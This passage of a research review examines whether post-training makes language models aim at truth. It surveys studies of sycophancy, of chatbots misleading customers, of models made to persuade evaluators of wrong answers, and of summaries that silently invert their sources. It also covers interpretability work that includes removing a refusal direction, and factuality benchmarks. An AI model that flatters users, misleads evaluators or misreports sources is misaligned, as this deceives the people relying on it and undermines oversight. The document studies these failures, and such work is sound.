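Some of the tuned chatbots' replies misled customers without containing false statements. One customer wanted an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the chatbot replied that two of the three televisions had no panel type listed and the third was not OLED. After RLHF, it said that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Counts of several kinds of misleading language all rose after RLHF. However, the people who checked these labels hardly agreed, so the counts are less reliable than the table of claims.

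### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the best-known case of approval conflicting with truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) traced it partly to human preferences. A statistical model using 23 features of paired replies from Anthropic's HH data predicted which reply people preferred 71.3% of the time. All else equal, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much that it became unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

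Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward makes this worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability p. Let A be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and C the average over the correcting ones. After ideal RLHF, the probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p)(A − C) / (pA + (1 − p)C).

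If A is 2 and C is 1, a model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time ends up agreeing 46% of the time, while one that starts at 1% rises only to about 2%. A mildly biased reward therefore has little effect on a model that already corrects the user almost every time. If C is larger than A, the same training reduces agreement.

Researchers gave a model factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the correcting answers a higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. As the researchers sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

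Later work weakens the case that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. In one test, a simulated user objected with increasing force to the model's correct answers to maths and medical questions. In another, the user described their views and asked for the model's opinion. The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer or sided with the user as base models, after SFT, after preference training and in their final release.

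| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66% → 53% → 48% → 43% | 71% → 92% → 92% → 92% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78% → 61% → 64% → 68% | 72% → 80% → 82% → 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59% → 51% → 45% → 46% | 72% → 85% → 92% → 94% |

On factual questions, all three final models kept their correct answers more often than their base models did. Preference training improved this in two models and slightly worsened it in the third. On opinion questions, agreement with the user rose a great deal in all three models, mostly from other stages of training. A model can agree with a user's politics without saying anything false, so the two columns measure different things.

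The base models' figures need some care, because a base model that reads an objection may predict that the other speaker will back down, as people often do. SmolLM3 gave up only 24.5% of its correct answers after an intermediate stage of training that came before SFT, and compared with that figure, SFT more than doubled the rate. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data. The new models may therefore have picked up human preferences through imitation.

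People's preference for agreement is also partly a preference for truth, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how agreeable the replies in three preference datasets were, and whether the user's claim was valid. Each margin below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

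| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the HH data, people favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on anonymous models, favoured agreement more in the second case. Training on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore produce a more sycophantic model than training with the same algorithm on Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from annotators in five countries.

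Some of the pressure to agree comes from the prompt rather than from training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

A model may also learn to make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this in ordinary RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to check an argument and ten to check a program. Training raised people's approval of the models' outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

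More worryingly, people accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained. For question answering, the rate rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task and from 47% to 70% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

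These numbers are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report finding major bugs in the code that they think made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't deny that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but nobody has yet shown that the other two results hold in a corrected setup.

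### Summaries that depart from their source

Approval and accuracy can also conflict when a model summarises a document that makes a false claim. An accurate summary has to report the claim, but raters may not like to see it repeated. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents to study this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study.

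A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a clearly separate note of disagreement. The researchers measured the gap between the share of faithful summaries for claims that models accept and the share for claims they reject. A model that only reported a document's content would have a gap of zero. All 22 models tested had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

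The gap was small after SFT and grew most during DPO. It went from 6.3 to 26.1 points in Tülu 3 8B, from 4.2 to 31.2 in Tülu 3 70B and from 5.0 to 11.3 in Olmo 3 7B. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then changed it only modestly.

DPO also made the departures harder to notice. On documents with health misinformation, false science or social prejudice, 91% of Tülu 3 70B's summaries were faithful after SFT and 36% after DPO. Most of the unfaithful summaries were silent inversions, which report the opposite of what the document claims without indicating the change. These rose from 6% to 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overall gap similar to the tuned Tülu model's, but on these subjects its most common failure, in 47% of cases, was refusing to write the summary, which the user can at least see.

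To test whether safety training was responsible, Zahraei and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the Tülu 3 data with and without the safety examples. Removing those examples cut the model's safety score after SFT from 88.2 to 49.6, but the overall gap shrank only from 9.7 to 8.7 points after SFT and from 21.8 to 20.2 after DPO. Safety data therefore explains very little of the overall gap, though it explains part of the problem on safety-related documents, where removing it brought an improvement of 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 after DPO. On documents with false facts or faulty maths, removing it made the models slightly less faithful.

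These results don't clearly count against a bias towards truth. Suppose a document claims that a safe vaccine is dangerous, and the summary says that researchers found it safe. The summary misreports the document but leaves the reader with a true belief about the vaccine. A model tuned to favour accepted facts might well make this mistake, and the gap on plain factual and mathematical errors suggests that some do. The results do count against the idea that these models have truth as a general aim. A model with that aim could report the claim and add that it is wrong, and the experimenters would have counted that summary as faithful.

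The documents were also unusually assertive. When seven models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, 37–46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but nearly all the silent inversions disappeared. Instead, the models mostly weakened the claims, for example by writing that somebody "alleges" something the post had stated as fact.

### Whether particular rewards are to blame

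A defender of post-training can reply that these experiments show faults in particular rewards. If a chatbot is rewarded for pleasing customers who can't check its claims, we should expect it to tell them what they want to hear.

The best evidence for this reply comes from the team that trained the marketplace chatbots. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues kept the same task, models and algorithms, but had the simulated customer give feedback only after it saw whether the product it had chosen met its needs. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot trained on either the earlier or the later feedback.

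| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings could not have told them apart. The chatbot trained on later feedback also did better on general tests of hallucination and sycophancy, though neither had any training outside the marketplace.

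Changing the preference data had a similar effect on summaries. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the DPO pairs so that the preferred summary was the faithful one, reran only the DPO stage, and cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. In Wen and colleagues' original experiment, rewarding correct answers made the models more accurate, and these models misled evaluators far less than those trained with imperfect rewards. However, that comparison may be affected by the bugs that Chandna and colleagues found.

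*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) instead blames the pairwise comparison itself. It argues that people's choices between two replies can't separate real quality from mere agreement, and that no amount of preference data can fix this. The results above make that hard to accept. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply when a moral claim was invalid, and *RLHS* also trained on pairwise comparisons. Comparisons can carry information about truth if the raters have that information. Giving it to them is difficult in practice because most questions have no outcome that a developer can show a rater immediately.

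The reply therefore refutes the claim that post-training in general makes models indifferent to truth. But it also implies that what a model says follows whatever the training favours, as the output-bias reading predicts. It doesn't show that any of these models would keep telling the truth once false answers won more approval.

A decisive experiment would vary only the reward. Researchers could train copies of one instruction-tuned model with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps. One copy would be rewarded for immediate satisfaction as judged by real people, one for statements that match the facts, and one for something unrelated to truth, such as short sentences. They would then test every copy on a subject absent from training, where users want a false answer, and measure its beliefs separately from its claims. If claims diverged from beliefs in every copy, the cause would be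 post-training itself, but if they diverged only in the copy trained on satisfaction, the cause would be the reward. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different algorithms on identical data because, as Zahraei and colleagues say of their own results, testing a single algorithm can't show whether the method or the preference signal is responsible.

The same setup could test whether a model aims at truth. Researchers could take the copy rewarded for truth and another that had become equally accurate by imitating correct answers, then briefly train both for customer satisfaction. If the copy rewarded for truth kept giving true answers that customers disliked for much longer than the other, its accuracy would be more than a habit that a new reward could replace.

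## Evidence from inside the models

If tuning makes a model favour true statements, it must do so by changing the network, and researchers can look for that change directly. For each token the model reads, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can read any hidden state, or overwrite it and let the model continue from there.

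### Probes, patching and steering

To build a linear probe, researchers run many true and false statements through a model and save the hidden state, a list of numbers, at the end of each. They then look for a weighted sum of these numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones, and test it on new statements. In a toy network with two numbers per hidden state, true statements might average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), so a probe would use the first number and ignore the second. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes true statements from false ones, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information.

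Activation patching tests whether a model uses information in its hidden states when it judges a statement. Researchers run the model on "The city of Paris is in France" and save its hidden states. Then they run it on "The city of Seattle is in France", replace one hidden state with the saved one from the same layer and position, and let the model finish. If its answer changes from "false" to "true", the answer depended on something in that state.

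Steering adds a chosen direction (a fixed list of numbers) to the hidden states as the model runs. If the answer changes, the later layers respond to that direction. A large change in almost any direction can disturb a network, so careful experimenters also try random directions of the same magnitude.

### The truthfulness direction before and after tuning

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) applied all three methods to the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and to versions with supervised fine-tuning only.

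The first experiment used patching on pairs of statements, like the two about Paris and Seattle, to map where in the network replacing a state affects the model's true-or-false verdict. The effects were concentrated at the subject, the object and the last token. On seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and tuned Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher. The figures for Mistral were similar, except on one set, where the fine-tuned version mostly called false statements true.

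These maps are coarse. Du and colleagues sorted the effects into 20 levels and set the lower ten to zero before comparing the maps, and individual positions still differed by up to half the scale. A map also shows only where a model retrieves a fact, so a model could switch its answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra" without any change in location.

They then patched hidden states from one version of a model into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base one. Tuned models can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, but they have also developed new ones that the base model can't use. The experiment doesn't show what the new representations contain.

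For the truthfulness direction, Du and colleagues took the difference between two averages:

d = (average of h(s) over true statements) − (average of h(s) over false statements),

where h(s) is the hidden state at the last token of statement s, taken at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. A probe built from d scores a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along this direction. The table shows how accurately two such probes classified statements inside the tuned models, one built from the tuned model's own hidden states and one from the base model's. The researchers built each probe from the other five sets of statements.

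| Statements about | Llama, own probe | Llama, base probe | Mistral, own probe | Mistral, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

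The largest gap is 3.8 points for Llama and 4.7 for Mistral, and in both cases the base model's probe did better.

Steering led to the same conclusion. The tuned Llama model judged "The city of Paris is in France" to be true with a probability of almost 100%. When the researchers subtracted d from its hidden states, it answered "false" with almost the same certainty, whether d came from the tuned model or the base one. Adding either version of d changed its answer for "The city of Paris is in China" to "true", with a probability of 94%.

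To summarise such results, they divided the change in P(true) − P(false) by the largest change possible. If steering moves this difference from −0.8 to 0.6, for example, the effect is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. These are the averages over the six sets of statements:

| Direction and model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base direction in the base model | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Tuned direction in the tuned model | 0.76 | 0.73 |
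| Base direction in the tuned model | 0.78 | 0.74 |

### The refusal direction

The results for refusal suggest that these methods can detect changes caused by tuning. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The base Llama model's direction was quite different from those of the tuned versions.

The fully tuned Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its hidden states cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut it only to 95%. Adding the tuned model's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8%.

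The contrast was weaker in some models. Adding the base direction made the version of Llama that had only been fine-tuned refuse 85% of harmless requests. In a small Qwen model, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. Du and colleagues conclude that the direction changes and transfers poorly from base to tuned models. That conclusion fits the final Llama model and Gemma 2 9B better than it fits Qwen.

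A base model seldom refuses anything, so its "refusal" direction may mostly reflect whether a request is about something harmful. Tuning would then have to connect that information to refusing. Developers also train chat models to decline questions when they lack the knowledge to answer, which matters more for factuality than refusing harmful requests.

### Signals that a name is familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal of whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

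"Do I Know This Entity?" used sparse autoencoders, networks that break each hidden state down into a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which have a recognisable meaning. One direction was active almost only on names the model knew, such as Michael Jordan, and another on names it didn't, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Both directions separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of entity tested: basketball players, films, cities and songs. The direction for unknown names was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

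The autoencoders had been trained only on the base models, yet the directions also affected the chat models' behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues pushed the smaller chat model along the unknown-name direction, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered its weights so that no part of the network could write to this direction, it declined far less often. When they pushed it along the known-name direction, it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. They used random directions from the same dictionary as a comparison.

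These results suggest that chat tuning gave an existing signal a new use. The experiment with altered weights is the best evidence for this, because it shows that much of the chat model's ordinary abstention depends on the direction. The steering results are less persuasive, since the pushes were about twice as large as the hidden states. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

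The signal affects recall as well as whether the model declines to answer. Pushing the hidden state towards "unknown" made later parts of the network attend less to the name, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the network from more interpretable parts, called features, mapped how these influence one another, and tested the results by changing the features in the real model.

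When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of such a person. "Can't answer" features caused this reply, and the chat format seemed to activate them, so declining was the default. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

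The circuit also explains a mistake Claude made when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the known-answer features, although the model couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, Claude eventually declined to answer. A circuit like this reduces false statements by responding to how familiar a name is, without checking whether any statement is true. Familiarity is usually a good guide to whether the model has the facts, but it fails for a well-known person's lesser-known work.

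Lindsey and colleagues report that they needed very strong interventions and that activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the explanation. They also studied only the released model. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", which they describe as the model operating as a base model. But the weights were the same, so the comparison shows the effect of the chat format rather than what the weights were like before tuning.

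Together the two studies make it likely that chat tuning repurposes a signal from pretraining, at least for abstention. Ferrando and colleagues connect the base model's signal to the chat model's behaviour, and Lindsey and colleagues describe a plausible circuit for that behaviour in a commercial system. Neither study followed one model through training to see when the connection formed.

### Whether output depends on the signal more after tuning

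The stable truthfulness direction is compatible with all three readings, so it doesn't show that tuning changes only style. Suppose a base model's hidden states already distinguish "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from the same claim about Sydney. If tuning changes only style, the direction stays the same and the model names Sydney as often as before, but in politer sentences. If tuning biases output towards truth, the later layers may start giving that direction more weight without changing the direction itself. The direction can also stay the same on the truth-aim reading, since an old state can take on a new function.

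The relevant test is what Herrmann and Levinstein call "use", applied before and after tuning. Du and colleagues mainly compared two directions within the tuned model, but their figures can also be used to compare the base and tuned models. The base direction had an average effect of 0.74 in the base Llama and 0.78 in the tuned one, and 0.66 in the base Mistral and 0.74 in the tuned one.

This is a small increase in the right direction, but sharpening could produce it. Suppose steering changes a model's probability of answering "true" from 10% to 90%, an effect of 0.89. If tuning squares the odds, the same steering changes the probability from about 1% to 99%, and the effect rises to 0.99. The tuned model looks more responsive to the truthfulness direction, although tuning has only made all its probabilities more extreme.

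Laubrock has stronger evidence from negated statements that the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus represented correctly but judged badly. When he patched each fine-tuned model's hidden states into its base version, halfway up the network and at the positions after the statement, the base models answered as well as the fine-tuned ones. OLMo 2's sensitivity rose from 0.63 to 3.26, and Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15. Patching the base models' states into the fine-tuned versions removed most or all of the improvement. Sharpening can't explain this, because it would make a model's wrong preferences more extreme instead of reversing them.

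Laubrock also tried steering the models along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. In the fine-tuned models, this moved the answers the right way, and by more than steering along comparison directions did. In the base models, the effect was no larger than chance would explain. He treats this only as a consistency check, because a direction measured at the point where a model forms its answer partly reflects the answer itself.

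For one kind of judgement, then, the output of two models came to depend more on information about truth. This counts against the strict style-only reading, but the skill may be narrow. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for requests to judge whether something was true or false, and found 2,685 in the collection used for OLMo 2 and an estimated 2,300 in the one used for Apertus. Both models had therefore been trained on this kind of question, where the output-bias reading predicts improvement.

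A user's opinion can still override a correct answer after tuning. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a tuned model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion began to affect the final position at around layer 12, but the model didn't start retrieving its answer until layer 17. A small group of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion.

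Researchers could test whether output depends more on truth after tuning by removing the truthfulness direction from the hidden states of a base model and its tuned version while both answer open questions. They would measure how much this lowers the log-odds of a true answer against an equally polished false one, then do the same for a control direction, such as one that separates formal from casual writing. For example, removing the truthfulness direction from the base model might lower the log-odds by 0.5, and removing the control might lower them by 0.2. If the figures after tuning are 1.0 and 0.4, both effects have doubled, and sharpening is enough to explain the change. If they are 1.5 and 0.2, the tuned model relies more on the truthfulness direction specifically. If the removal also erased most of what tuning had gained in favour of truth, the gain would have come through that direction.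 Repeating the experiment on subjects absent from training, and with users who push for a false answer, would help distinguish an aim of telling the truth from a bias.

Steering for truthfulness provides weaker evidence. If tuning already makes a model use its truth signals, steering should add less. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a well-known steering method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early and lightly tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 61.1% and 76.1% without any such method. In the main comparison on such models, no method for improving truthfulness during generation did better than simply changing the sampling temperature. However, the older and newer scores come from different judges, and most of those methods work on output probabilities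 rather than on a truthfulness direction.

### What simple true/false statements leave out

Du and colleagues tested the truthfulness direction on six sets of affirmative statements, most of which express a single fact. This may be why the direction seems so stable. Laubrock built a probe from simple statements about cities and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones. The direction apparently reflected whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After fine-tuning, a probe built the same way ranked the true negated statements higher, weakly in OLMo 2 and strongly in Apertus. On these harder statements, then, tuning did change what the direction represents, at least in these two models.

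*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that truth directions also depend on the layer and the task, appearing in earlier layers for factual statements and in later ones for reasoning problems. Instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction and how well it generalised. Comparing base and tuned models at one layer with one prompt could therefore miss a difference between them, or show one that comes from the prompt.

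The direction for ordinary facts also fails when a model gives up its own answer to please a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected cases of what they call sycophantic lying, in which a model switched to an answer suggested by a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth identified these cases with an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

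Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods inside the network. "Lying" may be too strong a word, because when somebody with a PhD in mathematics says the answer is A, that is some evidence for A. Tuned models may therefore represent the user's answer as true more often than base models do, which would also make the probes less useful. In either case, tuning affected how the network represents truth when approval matters.

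They also tested steering on questions from SimpleQA Verified, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Most directions specific to one kind of truth helped slightly, while the direction common to all kinds slightly reduced the model's preference for right answers. This counts somewhat against the idea that a single internal marker guides everything a model writes, although the common direction also covered sycophancy, which may have made it work less well for plain facts. Steering mostly strengthened the model's preference for right answers it already favoured, and had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the wrong one.

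Judging a finished statement is also easier than producing one. A model may recognise "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and still write "Sydney" when asked for the capital. Research on models' own answers addresses this gap. Laubrock cites *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that probes can indicate whether a model's answer is correct better than its output does, and Ying and colleagues cite it for the finding that such probes transfer poorly between tasks. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar signal in the hidden states of a tuned Gemma model. On questions the model did not decline, one direction, read just before the answer began, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Tuning had taught this model to decline some questions, but it still answered others wrongly when its hidden states indicated a likely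 error.

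## Factual behaviour of deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used open models that are small by current standards. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on larger models. Testing them shows whether people now get reliable answers, but not how much of that reliability comes from post-training. Developers rarely release the base models behind these products, and a new version may also have more parameters, newer pretraining data, more time to reason or better web search.

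How reliable a system has to be depends on its use. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than a false claim about how many people a lift can hold. In its published rules for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't say by how much. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. ChatGPT hedged only by writing that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings.

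### Four leading models and a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA's questions. The models first saw only the question. Then the prompt also stated how much credit they would get for abstaining, which made the best strategy the same as under a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points per error. The table shows the results without any stated penalty, and the average score per question when an error loses one point. Subtracting that score from the accuracy gives the error rate.

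| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 not stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When the prompt didn't state the penalty, Claude declined about a third of the questions and Gemini about 1%. Stating it raised all four scores, so the models must have dropped more wrong answers than right ones. They evidently had some information about which answers were doubtful, but didn't fully use it until the prompt stated the penalty.

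The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the models may also have estimated their chances well and failed to apply the threshold. SimpleQA's questions are also unusually hard, so a level of confidence that suits everyday questions would be too high here.

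The researchers then added a check in which the model answers each question twice, reads both answers and abstains if they disagree. When the prompt stated no penalty, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. It also lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, which discourages its use where models are ranked by accuracy. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check improved the scores at every penalty.

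For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and between 14% and 27% of the right ones. Huang and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers was almost useless for detecting errors in small tuned models. That doesn't seem to hold for these larger systems, perhaps because they reason before they answer, so a second attempt is more likely to differ from the first.

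### Two models with similar accuracy

GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA only because it abstained more often. Kalai and colleagues found this by telling both models to guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
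| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The two models then made about equally many errors, so GPT-5-mini's much lower error rate also came from abstaining. It abstained fairly selectively. With the ordinary prompt, 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered roughly another 62% of the questions but got only about 9% of those right.

This is probably an effect of post-training, because a difference in knowledge can't explain it. Even so, when GPT-5-mini did answer, it was wrong more often than right. The jump in errors under the second prompt doesn't show that the model is indifferent to truth, since people also guess in an exam when a blank scores nothing.

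The exact figures depend on the setup. In their 2025 companion post, Kalai and colleagues reported that the same small GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions and got 26% wrong. The model's abstention rate differed by 11 percentage points between the two tests.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a broader test in *AA-Omniscience*, produced for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

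When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's good results to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's mainly to higher accuracy. It suggested that xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model before Gemini 3 Pro because of its size, reportedly 3 trillion parameters, and the computation spent on pretraining. If so, some of the differences between models had little to do with post-training.

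Scores have since risen much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. The firm defines hallucination rate unusually, as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. The table compares Fable 5.2 with Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis listed as the leader earlier in 2026. The last two columns are approximate and derived from the other figures.

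| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about ten percentage points fewer of the questions than its predecessor, nearly all because it gave more right answers. The predecessor's hallucination rate, the share of questions it got wrong among those it didn't answer correctly, was 63%. With the same hallucination rate, Fable 5.2 would still have been wrong on only about 13% of all the questions. When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

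The comparison is rough because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, because across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

More accurate answers could come from better pretraining, from post-training that brings out more of what a model knows, or from more reasoning. Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right at its highest effort setting and 77% two settings lower. Both entries list a fallback, which presumably means that another model answers some of the questions.

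Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, give fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2 but also fewer right ones. Their hallucination rates are 4%, so whatever their accuracy, they answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Their net scores are no higher than 64, the third-best result, and with so few errors they can't be right on more than about 66% of questions. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if the penalty for an error is one point. With a nine-point penalty, its score drops to about −29 per hundred questions, and the Gemini models score much higher unless they get hardly anything right.

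This is a large change from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which almost always gave a wrong answer on SimpleQA when it didn't give a right one. Greater knowledge can't easily explain the difference, because the hallucination rate excludes questions a model answers correctly. Google most likely trained the newer models to abstain, though the two tests have different questions.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model answers many questions correctly. The lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Given how the rate is defined, the model must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right, which was presumably most of them.

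### What developers report

Benchmark questions are much harder than most of what people ask. The news site Aigazine attributes the following figures to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the safety report published with the model. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 7.3% of GPT-5's responses contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. Another model with web access graded these responses, so it may have missed some errors. By comparison, GPT-5 got 44% of SimpleQA's questions wrong.

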